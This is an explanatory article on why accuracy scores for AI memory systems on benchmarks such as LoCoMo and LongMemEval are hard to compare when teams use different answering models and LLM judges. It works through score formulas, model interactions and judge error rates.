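# Comparing benchmark accuracy when systems use different answering models and different judges

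## What a benchmark accuracy figure depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. AI developers run their systems on the questions and publish the accuracy, which is the percentage answered correctly. When the answers are free text, one language model usually writes each answer and another marks it. The developers choose both models, and those choices also affect the accuracy, as does the code around the models. Readers still tend to compare the percentages directly because every developer starts from the same questions.

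Suppose two memory systems, A and B, report 82% and 86% accuracy on the same benchmark. A memory system is software that stores what a user told a chatbot in earlier conversations and retrieves it when needed. The two teams used different answering models, which write the answers, and different judges, which mark the answers right or wrong, usually against the answer key. B's lead of 4 percentage points therefore does not show that it has the better memory.

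A four-point lead would be good by the standards of the field. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that their memory system, SoMem, beat its strongest rival by 2 to 3.1 points on each of three benchmarks. But SoMem's score on one of those benchmarks rose from 76.5% to 90.2% when they replaced the language model that built its memory and wrote its answers. On a longer version of another, its pass rate rose from 69.3% to 84.1% when they replaced the judge.

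### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Many of the examples come from two benchmarks for long-term memory. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older one, LoCoMo. Pairs of language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, chatted with each other over many sessions, and human annotators then corrected the conversations. The set that memory developers use has ten conversations, averaging about 27 sessions each, and the questions ask for facts about the two speakers.

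LoCoMo has 1,986 question-answer pairs, but the usual test covers only 1,540 of them, as in the evaluation of *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), another memory system. The missing 446 are adversarial questions, which a system should recognise as unanswerable. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, left them out because they had no reference answers for them. The paper on the memory system *AMA* (2026) breaks down the remaining 1,540:

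- 841 single-hop questions, with the answer in one place
- 282 multi-hop questions, which combine several sessions
- 321 questions about time
- 96 open-domain questions, which need knowledge or inference beyond the conversation

The original scoring did not use a judge. The benchmark's project page reports F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the answer key. Chhikara and colleagues objected that "Alice is born in July" overlaps heavily with the correct "Alice was born in March". Three of the five words match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.6. They added a judge that receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and returns CORRECT or WRONG. Its prompt includes instructions to "be generous with your grading" and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. Fu and colleagues still used that wording in November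 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as judge.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They test five abilities: extracting a fact, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and declining to answer when the user never mentioned the matter. Each question has its own chat history, in which a few sessions hold the evidence and the rest are unrelated. In the common version, LongMemEval-S, a history is about 115,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). The judge marks each answer yes or no, following instructions that vary with the type of question. For questions about time, it must accept an answer of 19 days when the correct answer is 18. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found over 97% agreement with human experts. Fu and colleagues also varied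 the judging prompt by question type but used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which Wu and colleagues did not check against experts.

### One question from start to finish

One LongMemEval question is "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" The answer in the key is 50, a number the user never mentions. The user says in one chat that they average 40 hours a week, and in another, while asking for help with a résumé, that they work ten more during campaign seasons.

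The evaluation harness, the code that runs the test, first feeds the history to the system session by session. The memory layer is the component under test, the part its authors claim credit for. It stores something from each session and retrieves passages that look relevant when the harness poses the question. The harness puts those passages and the question into a prompt, and the answering model writes a reply. The judge then compares the reply with the answer key. After repeating this process for 500 questions, the harness calculates accuracy by dividing the number of replies judged correct by 500.

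Suppose the system replies "about 40 hours", which is wrong. The final percentage doesn't show why. The memory layer may have lost the remark about campaign seasons, or it may have retrieved both remarks and the answering model failed to add them. Wu and colleagues isolated the second kind of failure by giving models only the sessions that contained the evidence, as if retrieval were perfect. GPT-4o then answered 87% of questions correctly, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 71%. Instructing the models to take notes before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 92.4% but didn't change the smaller model's.

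Grading adds its own uncertainty. If the reply had been "around 40, and more in campaign season", it would fail under LongMemEval's rule, which counts an answer with only part of the required information as wrong. The same sort of answer could well pass under LoCoMo's generous rule. Even a careful judge depends on the answer key. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) counted 99 errors in the benchmark's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation contains only the phrase "this beauty" and a photo captioned "a red sports car".

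### The score as a formula

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, wrote this chain as a set of nested functions. Their subject was cybersecurity tests for language models, but the formula fits any benchmark. For a model m, the score is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

and it reads from the inside out.

| Letter | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| D | Dataset | The questions, their histories and the answer key, errors included |
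| P | Prompt specification | Instructions, worked examples, chat formatting and the required form of the answer |
| I | Inference | How model m generates its reply: sampling settings, length limit, the strings that end generation |
| E | Extraction and scoring | Finding the answer in the reply and marking it, by exact match, by program or by a judge |
| A | Aggregation | Combining the marks on single questions into one figure |

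The last stage, averaging the marks into one figure, can change the result by several points. On LoCoMo, SoMem scored 94.5% on single-hop questions, 83.3% on multi-hop, 88.2% on temporal and 59.4% on open-domain. Fu and colleagues counted every question equally and reported 89.0%. A plain mean of the four categories, from the same answers and marks, would be 81.4%, because the 96 open-domain questions would then weigh as much as the 841 single-hop ones. Earlier stages can change a score far more. Berriche and colleagues found, across eight benchmarks and ten models, that a single pipeline choice could shift a model's score by more than 80 points.

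Two additions fit the formula to systems A and B. A memory layer c works on the histories before they reach the prompt, and the judge j sits inside E:

S(c, m, j) = A(E<sub>j</sub>(I(m, P(c(D)))))

(The A here is still aggregation, not system A.) System A's 82% is S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>A</sub>, j<sub>A</sub>) and system B's 86% is S(c<sub>B</sub>, m<sub>B</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>). Even if the two teams' harnesses were otherwise identical, the 4 points would be the sum of three differences:

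- S(c<sub>B</sub>, m<sub>B</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>) − S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>B</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>), the effect of the memory layer
- S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>B</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>) − S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>A</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>), the effect of the answering model
- S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>A</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>) − S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>A</sub>, j<sub>A</sub>), the effect of the judge

Nobody has measured the two intermediate scores, S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>B</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>) and S(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>A</sub>, j<sub>B</sub>), so the parts could be +4, 0 and 0, or they could equally be −3, +5 and +2. In the second case, B's memory layer is worse than A's, and B scores higher only because of its answering model and judge. The split can also change with the order of the swaps, since a memory layer may help one answering model more than another.

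In the formula, changing the judge affects only E, so A's developers could get the missing score for another judge by re-grading their stored answers. Changing the answering model affects I, so they would have to generate every answer again to get the missing score for another model.

### What makes two figures comparable

Two figures are comparable for a given claim if one can attribute the difference between them to the thing the claim is about. The claim has to come first, because the same two figures can support one claim and be useless for another. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) sets out a similar rule with three conditions. The two scores must have the same target, the same boundary around the thing being compared, and compatible test conditions. Compatible conditions may differ in factors that the declared target allows to vary.

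Comparability differs from reproducibility, which means that someone else who runs the same configuration gets the same figure. If an outsider reran A and B and again got 82% and 86%, both results would be reproducible, but the 4-point difference would be as hard to interpret as before. The terms overlap in the literature. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting test results, has separate signals for reproducibility and comparability, but its comparability signal is the share of models whose scores on a benchmark agree, within a threshold, across the sources that report them. For the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it draws on seven sources. High agreement among them would be good evidence that differences between the testers' harnesses hardly affect those models' scores, but it would not show whether A's memory layer is better than B's.

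A benchmark is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Penfieldlabs argues that LongMemEval-S is not valid because a history of 115,000 tokens fits into the input of most current models, so a system can answer without remembering anything selectively. If that is right, even a perfectly matched comparison on LongMemEval-S would partly rank systems on how well they read long inputs.

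Accuracy figures also contain random noise, which has two main sources. The smaller is variation between runs of the same configuration. Chhikara and colleagues evaluated each method ten times, and the overall scores had standard deviations of only 0.12 to 0.23 points. The larger source is the limited number of questions. If each question is treated as an independent draw and the two systems' results as unrelated, the gap between 82% and 86% on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of about 2.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 8.5 points. With 1,540 questions, the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 6.6 points.

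That calculation is rough. A and B answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would usually make the gap more certain. But LoCoMo's questions come from just ten conversations and are not independent, so Fu and colleagues resampled whole conversations when they computed intervals. More questions reduce this kind of noise but don't remove the effect of a lenient judge, which they only estimate more precisely.

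Readers need to know how two figures were produced to judge whether they are comparable, and often they can't find out. Moghadasi (2026) wrote *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two papers that reported different numbers for the same benchmark and model name, with no way to tell why. Moghadasi scored benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their own evaluation. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

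### Three questions for one pair of scores

A researcher may compare 82% and 86% to find out which language model is better. That would require the systems to match in everything except the model. A and B also differ in their memory layers and judges, so the researcher can't tell from these figures which model is better.

The developer of a memory layer wants to know which component is better, and memory papers mostly make claims of this kind. Such a comparison requires the same answering model, the same judge and the same harness. In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, every method used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to build its memory and write its answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers. They also ran SoMem with other models and got higher scores, up to 92.7% on LoCoMo against 89.0%, but kept those results out of the ranking. By that standard, A and B are not comparable either, however carefully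 each team ran its own test.

A customer choosing between two finished products has a third question, which is how accurately each one answers. The different answering models don't prevent this comparison, because the model is part of what the customer gets. If B's developers picked a stronger one, that is a real advantage of B. The judge is not part of either product, however, so the comparison is fair only if the same judge marks both sets of answers or someone shows that the two judges mark alike. If both teams have kept their answers, re-grading them with one judge would settle this with little work. Until then, part of the 4-point difference may come from differences between the judges.

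The answer to the product question also applies only to B with the answering model it had on the day of the test. A company that plans to buy B's memory layer and connect it to its own model needs an answer to the component question, and the two published figures are not enough to give one.

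## When the answering models differ

Mastra, a company that makes software for building AI agents, tested one memory system with four answering models. The system, Observational Memory, replaces old chat messages with dated notes that a second model writes in the background. Barnes (2026), in *Observational Memory*, reported these scores on LongMemEval-S:

| Answering model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
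| GPT-4o | 84.23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.87% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the notes each time and GPT-4o judged all the answers, so only the answering model differed. The score changed by 10.6 points. The memory system made a larger difference. With GPT-4o answering, the full-context baseline, which gives the model the whole history and no memory component, scored 60.20%, 24 points below Observational Memory.

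Part of the 10.6-point gap comes from the averaging, because Mastra gives the benchmark's six question types equal weight. Barnes lists the number of correct answers of each type, and these add up to 424 out of 500 with GPT-4o and 468 with GPT-5 mini. Counting every question equally gives scores of 84.8% and 93.6%, a gap of 8.8 points.

*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes another memory system and gives results for three answering models. GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B are open-weight models from OpenAI.

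| Answering model | Model that built the memory | LongMemEval-S | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 89.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B judged all of Hindsight's answers. Both the answering model and the memory-building model change between the first two rows, so either or both could have caused the gains of 5.4 and 2.5 points. Only the answering model changes between the last two rows, which differ by 2.4 points on LongMemEval-S and 3.9 on LoCoMo. The rival memory systems' LongMemEval-S scores in the same table come from another company's report and were judged by GPT-4o.

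### Why a stronger model scores higher

A stronger model is better at answering questions from the text it receives. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems with three answering models, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge throughout. It also gave each model only the evidence, as Wu and colleagues did, to simulate perfect retrieval. On LongMemEval-S, Qwen3.5-4B then answered 73.4% of the questions correctly and the larger Qwen3.6-27B answered 84.6%. No memory system was involved, so the 11-point gap comes from the models' ability to combine facts, compare dates and follow the question. The larger model will keep much of that advantage with any memory system that finds the evidence.

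Retrieved text also contains passages irrelevant to the question, which distract some models more than others. Barnes lists 82.4% for GPT-4o when it reads only the one to three relevant conversations, and 60.2% when it reads all fifty or so. In He and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell when models read the full history instead of only the evidence, by 14.8 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 16.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The larger Qwen model was more accurate than the smaller one, but its accuracy fell slightly more.

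A model that accepts longer inputs has a further advantage when the history is long. *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark of long histories in which facts change repeatedly, compared Qwen3.6-35B, limited to 65,000 tokens, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, limited to a million, using the same exact-match scoring and no judge. Switching to Gemini improved full-context performance by 55.7%, but improved systems that used retrieval or memory by an average of only 1.7%. The full-context gain reflects both reading skill and the amount of text each model could take in. The smaller gain suggests that shortening the input can remove much of a stronger model's advantage, although Mastra's notes did not do so on LongMemEval-S.

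Finally, models can answer some questions from their own knowledge. With no chat history at all, both Qwen models got 9.0% of LongMemEval-S right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 17.6%. These scores don't come only from knowledge, since the right response to some questions is to decline to answer. LoCoMo's open-domain questions depend on outside knowledge more directly. When Fu and colleagues gave several models the same stored memory, Qwen 3.8 Flash answered 74.0% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 67.7%, a difference of only six answers out of 96.

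### Model choices behind the model name

Two papers can name the same answering model and still differ in other model choices. One is the model that builds the memory. Fu and colleagues had three models build a memory for LoCoMo and four models answer from each one, with GPT-4o-mini judging throughout. The overall accuracies were:

| Memory built by | GPT-5.6 Luna answers | Gemini 3 Flash answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash answers | Qwen 3.8 Flash answers |
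|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 90.1% |

Qwen 3.8 Flash was the best of the four answering models on the memory that GPT-5.6 Luna had built, and the worst on the memory that DeepSeek had built. All twelve scores lie within about 3 points of each other, but that spread is larger than Fu and colleagues' lead over the strongest rival system on LoCoMo.

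A comparison described as using one shared model may use it only for answering. *EverMemOS* (2026) compares a memory system of that name with several rivals on LoCoMo, using the same answering model for all. But four of the rivals ran through their makers' online services, which built the memories with their own settings.

Most memory systems also use an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. He et al. tried five embedding models in a plain retrieval system, which searches the raw history without building a memory. With Qwen3.6-27B as the answering model, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 78.2%.

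The amount of retrieved text mattered more. The memory system HippoRAG2 scored 68.2% with five retrieved items and 78.2% with ten, again with Qwen3.6-27B. Mem-T, another system, rose from 67.2% with five items to 75.0% with fifteen. But a third system, PlugMem, did worse with thirty items than with fifteen. An item can be one sentence in one system and a summary of a whole session in another, so ten items can contain much more text in one system than in another. He and colleagues instead tried to give the model the same share of each system's store.

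Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, is harder to match. In Fu and colleagues' tests, more effort usually improved the answers, but some models levelled off or got worse at the highest setting. On BEAM, another benchmark of long conversations, GPT-6 Luna gave better answers at extra-high effort than at high effort, with fewer searches and fewer total tokens. Providers also implement the settings differently, so two models set to "high" may do very different amounts of computation.

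A model's name can be ambiguous because providers release several dated versions under it. Two teams that both report "GPT-4o" may have used different versions. Once the provider withdraws a version, teams that used it cannot rerun their tests.

### When the ranking reverses

A stronger answering model can add more points to one memory layer than to another, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting the same number from every score. Barnes points out that moving from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro added 9.0 points to Observational Memory and only 3.6 to Supermemory, a rival. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another, and a large enough interaction reverses the ranking.

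Take two invented memory layers, A and B, and two invented answering models, X and Y. The judge and everything else stay the same.

| | Model X | Model Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layer A | 78 | 84 | 81 |
| Memory layer B | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| A minus B | +4 | −2 | +1 |

Memory layer A scores 4 points higher than B with model X, but B scores 2 points higher than A with model Y, so either column alone would mislead a reader about the other model. The interaction is 4 − (−2) = 6 points, which is also the difference between what B gains from switching from model X to model Y (12 points) and what A gains (6).

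A's average is one point higher than B's, but that lead depends on giving the two models equal weight. If model Y has weight w and model X has weight 1 − w, A averages 78 + 6w and B averages 74 + 12w. B moves ahead once w exceeds two thirds, for instance if three quarters of users have model Y.

Published figures usually come from different cells of such a table. If A's developers report 78 with model X and B's report 86 with model Y, B appears to lead by 8 points. That lead can be split in two ways. With model Y, B's memory scores 2 points higher than A's, and the better model adds the other 6. With model X, B's memory scores 4 points lower than A's, and the better model adds 12. If each developer had used the other's model, A would have reported 84 and B 74, and A would appear to lead by 10.

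He and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on LongMemEval-S:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 57.6% | 78.8% |
| Mem-T | 71.0% | 75.0% |

The same model judged all four sets of answers. Mem-T led LightMem by 13.4 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 3.8 with the larger one. The 3.8-point difference could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The 17-point change in the gap is far too large to be chance. The answering step explains only part of that change, because LightMem also used the Qwen model under test to build its memory, while Mem-T kept a separate model that its developers had trained for the job.

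*IFCMemoryBench* (2026) isolated the answering model more cleanly. Its 143 questions about digital building plans depend on facts from earlier project sessions. The paper stored the memories once, kept Grok-4.3 as the judge, and changed only the agent that searches the memory and writes the answer. With Grok-4.3 as the agent, the memory system Mem0 came first with 32.4%, ahead of a file-based memory with 24.5%, although the confidence intervals overlapped. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the file-based memory came first. The paper attributes the change to how much each agent searched. Gemini searched Mem0's store 8.1 times per task, and Grok searched it 1.7 times. The file-based memory gained most, partly because the agent received its summary in full and could check details against the original messages.

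Other studies have found that rankings mostly hold when the answering model changes. *SubtleMemory* (2026) compared six memory systems under four answering models. The rank correlations between models ran from 0.899 to 1.000, where 1 means an identical order, and the same three systems always led. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) kept the stored memories of six systems but replaced a Gemini answering model with Qwen3-32B. A-MEM fell from 88.4 to 72.8 and Mem0 stayed at 41.5, but only two systems changed places, and they had been less than 3 points apart. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) compared two memory systems on four tests, then repeated the tests with two other answering models. Each system still led on the tests where it had led before, but one lead shrank from 35.0 points to 7.6, which is within the noise between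 runs.

These results are consistent because two systems change places only if the interaction is larger than the gap between them. Changing the answering model can therefore reverse a 3-point gap but not a 40-point one, and the gaps reported in memory papers are mostly closer to the smaller size. In Barnes's figures, changing the answering model increased Observational Memory's lead over Supermemory from 2.6 to 8.1 points, a change of 5.4 points before rounding.

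### Gain over a full-context baseline

A common repair is to report how far a memory layer improves on the full-context score of its own answering model. Write S(c, m) for the score of memory layer c with model m, and F(m) for the full-context score of that model under the same judge. The gain is then

G(c, m) = S(c, m) − F(m)

When two memory layers use the same model, F(m) cancels, and the difference in gains equals the difference in scores. The repair can only matter when the models differ. In that case it depends on an assumption, which one can see by writing the difference in gains as

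G(A, X) − G(B, Y) = [S(A, Y) − S(B, Y)] + [G(A, X) − G(A, Y)]

The first bracket is the fair comparison of the two memory layers, with both using model Y. The second is zero only if A adds the same number of points to both models. Suppose the full-context scores in the invented example are 60 with model X and 80 with model Y. A then gains 18 points with X and 4 with Y, while B gains 6 with Y. Comparing A's 18 with B's 6 makes A look three times as effective, although B beats A by 2 points when both use Y. The 12-point difference is −2 from the fair comparison plus 14 from using different models.

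The published figures for Observational Memory and Hindsight show the same problem. Hindsight with GPT-OSS-20B scored 83.6%, a gain of 44.6 points over the same model with the full history (39.0%). Observational Memory gained 24.0 points with GPT-4o. Hindsight's gain is almost twice as large, but the final scores are only 0.6 points apart. The gains differ almost entirely because Hindsight's baseline was 21 points lower. The two systems also had different judges.

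*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a memory system's gain carries over from one answering model to another. Three answering models attempted 40 shopping tasks, each with six dependent steps, with and without memory. The judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the model inside the memory systems stayed the same. The baseline was an agent without memory, not one with the full history. The table shows the share of steps completed.

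| Answering model | No memory | With Mem0 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6% | 37.8% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 22.8% | −0.1 |

The interaction between memory system and answering model was statistically significant, but not when Waseem and colleagues left out GPT-5.5. Their results are strong evidence that Mem0's gain with GPT-5.5 does not predict its gain with other models, but weaker evidence that the gain differs between Claude and Gemini.

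A memory system's measured gain also depends on the baseline. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.6-27B, LightMem scored 10.4 points above full context but 2.6 points below plain retrieval with two rounds of searching. That retrieval system beat all eleven memory systems on LongMemEval-S with every answering model. A model's full-context score can vary with the test setup. Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026) found in *SmartSearch* that LoCoMo full-context scores ranged from 77.1% to 91.2% across test frameworks, which also differed in their judges and prompts.

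### Headroom

A memory layer can raise accuracy by at most the headroom, which is the distance between the baseline and the highest attainable score. A five-point gain removes one error in eight from a baseline of 60%, but half of the errors from a baseline of 90%. The errors that remain at 90% are probably harder, since the model made them with the whole history in its context.

Dividing the gain by the headroom gives the share of the available improvement that the memory layer achieved:

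g = (S − F) / (C − F)

If the ceiling C is 100%, Observational Memory with GPT-4o achieved 60% of the available improvement and Hindsight with GPT-OSS-20B achieved 73%. The two systems are closer on this measure than on raw gain, but they are still not comparable. GPT-OSS-20B lost far more accuracy than GPT-4o from reading the full history, so Hindsight had more errors that were easy to fix.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Because LoCoMo's answer key contains errors, penfieldlabs estimates that a perfect system would score about 93.6%. By that estimate, a memory layer that starts from 90% can gain at most 3.6 points, while one that starts from 60% can gain up to 33.6. Fu and colleagues' best combination of models scored 93.25%, close to that limit.

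The answering model's score when it reads only the evidence sets another limit. GPT-4o scores 82.4% this way on LongMemEval-S. Observational Memory's 84.23% is slightly higher, but Barnes says the difference could be chance. A better memory would add little with GPT-4o, while a better answering model added up to 10.6 points.

Stronger answering models also raise the full-context baseline. In He and colleagues' tests, full-context accuracy on LongMemEval-S was 58.6% with Qwen3.5-4B, 68.4% with Qwen3.6-27B and 84.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The memory system A-Mem improved on these scores by 11.8, 11.0 and 0 points. The memory systems were tested on only 100 questions with Luna, so A-Mem's true gain there could be several points higher or lower. On LoCoMo, with GPT-6 Luna answering, Fu and colleagues found that the full-context baseline scored 84.2%, higher than five of the seven memory systems they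 tested. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system on LongMemEval scored 65.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 66.6% for the full-context baseline.

A memory layer that adds no accuracy may still be worth having because it can make each answer cheaper by shortening the input, a benefit that accuracy comparisons don't measure. Observational Memory sent the answering model about 30,000 tokens per question on average, roughly a quarter of the full history.

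### Scoring the combination

Users buy a memory layer and a model together, so one can object that benchmarks should score the combination, using whichever model suits the memory layer best. Waseem and colleagues recommend evaluating the complete configuration for this reason. The interaction between memory layer and model strengthens the objection, because it means no answering model is neutral. If everyone had to test with GPT-4o, Observational Memory would lose much of the lead over Supermemory that it has with Gemini 3 Pro.

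The objection is right for someone buying a finished product, but a combination's score is only useful to someone who will use that combination. A company committed to Gemini 3.5 Flash would learn from Waseem and colleagues' results that Mem0 is not worth adding for similar tasks. If it looked only at the best combination, Mem0 with Claude Opus 4.8, it might conclude the opposite. Companies also replace their answering models every few months and may keep the stored memories for years, so they need to know how a memory layer performs with several models.

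Scoring only the best combination would also reward developers for trying more models. Mastra's leaderboard lists Observational Memory with GPT-5 mini at 94.87% and the memory system Zep with GPT-4o at 71.2%, a gap of 23.7 points. When both use GPT-4o, the gap is 13.0 points. That smaller gap is evidence about the memory systems, at least for users of GPT-4o. The rest comes from Mastra's choice of a newer answering model, and Zep might have gained more or less from the same change. A developer who wants credit for the memory layer therefore has to run the rival systems with the newer model too, as in a crossed design.

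## When the judges differ

Two teams can get identical replies from the same memory layer and answering model and still publish different accuracies, because one judge accepts replies that the other rejects. SoMem's pass rate on one benchmark rose by 14.8 points when its developers replaced the judge.

### How a judge marks an answer

The marking instructions given to judges vary widely, even for a single benchmark. *ERSkill* (2026), a paper on memory retrieval, reproduces LoCoMo's generous prompt in its appendix. For questions about time, this prompt accepts a phrase like "last Tuesday" if it refers to the right date. *CoMem* (2026), which describes a way to reuse a model's earlier computations, applied a stricter rule to the same 1,540 questions. Its judge, GPT-4o, accepted any reply that meant the same as the reference answer but rejected replies that left something out. In the LoCoMo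 prompt's example, a speaker asks what they got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the reference answer is "A shell necklace". If a system replied "some jewellery from a beach stall", the generous rule would probably accept it, and the stricter rule should reject it. The prompt in *MemFlow* (2026), a paper on memory for small language models, falls between the two. It is lenient on phrasing and strict on facts, but allows partial matches that contain the key information.

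Judges also differ in what they write before the verdict. Berriche and colleagues had their judge copy the reply's final answer uncorrected, then compare it with the key. The judge wrote a one-sentence justification only after the verdict, so the justification could not influence it. Other prompts make the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 judges by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked the same 600 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, and could see the reference answers. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst judge's was 92.7%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled most of the correct verdicts by a majority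 vote of the same judges, which would hide any error that nearly all of them share.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the most detailed prompt, the figure was 52.4%, and most of the other errors were correct answers that a stricter judge rejected. The judge's model affected the kind of error even more than the prompt did. On answers where almost all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 made few errors, all by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made few, all by accepting wrong ones. Reasoning effort hardly changed the accuracy or the balance of errors.

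The balance matters because the two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions. If a judge errs on a share e of all answers, and a share L of its errors are wrong answers that it accepts, then

reported accuracy − true accuracy = eL − e(1 − L) = e(2L − 1)

A judge with a 3.5% error rate would inflate the score by 2.2 points if its mix of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers matched the shortest prompt's, and by 0.2 points if it matched the most detailed prompt's. Two judges that are both 96.5% accurate could score the same answers 7 points apart if one erred only by accepting wrong answers and the other only by rejecting correct ones.

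### How judge errors reverse a ranking

The formula above uses the judge's error rate on one set of answers. To predict how the judge will affect another system's score, we need its error rates on correct and wrong answers separately. Sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub>, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q<sub>0</sub>, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

Let θ be a system's true accuracy. Its correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge accepts a share q<sub>1</sub> of them. Its wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge accepts a share 1 − q<sub>0</sub> of those by mistake. The reported accuracy p is the sum of the two:

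p = θ·q<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)

Systems A and B reported 82% and 86% accuracy, but A could actually be 85% correct with a strict judge, and B 80% correct with a lenient one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, θ | 85% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub> | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Judge's specificity, q<sub>0</sub> | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers accepted, θ·q<sub>1</sub> | 80.75% | 78.4% |
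| Wrong answers accepted, (1 − θ)(1 − q<sub>0</sub>) | 0.75% | 8.0% |
| Reported accuracy, p | 81.5% | 86.4% |

A is 5 points more accurate than B but scores 4.9 points lower. Most of the reversal comes from how the judges grade wrong answers. B's judge accepts two in five of them, which adds 8 points to B's score, while A's judge adds less than one point to A's. If the teams had swapped judges, A would have scored 89.3% and B 77.0%, and A's lead would have looked more than twice as large as it is.

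Using one judge for both systems prevents the reversal, provided that it makes errors at the same rates on both. Rearranging the formula gives

p = (1 − q<sub>0</sub>) + J·θ, where J = q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1

J is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell right from wrong, such as a judge that accepts everything. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes the first term:

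p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> = J(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J, so it keeps its sign as long as J is positive. A would lead by 4.5 points under the strict judge (J = 0.90) and by 2.9 points under the lenient judge (J = 0.58). Both judges rank the systems correctly, but a judge whose error rates differ between systems could reverse the ranking.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If the two systems' results are unrelated, detecting A's lead with the same confidence takes about 1.4 times as many questions with the strict judge as with a perfect one, and about 2.2 times as many with the lenient judge.

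The same judge can overstate one system's accuracy and understate another's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

θ = (1 − q<sub>0</sub>) / (2 − q<sub>0</sub> − q<sub>1</sub>)

A judge's errors cancel out at one level of true accuracy. The judge overstates the accuracy of systems below that level and understates the accuracy of systems above it. For the strict judge the level is 50%, so it understates A's 85%. For the lenient judge it is about 95%, so that judge overstates the accuracy of almost every system.

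### Vague answers and wrong keys on LoCoMo

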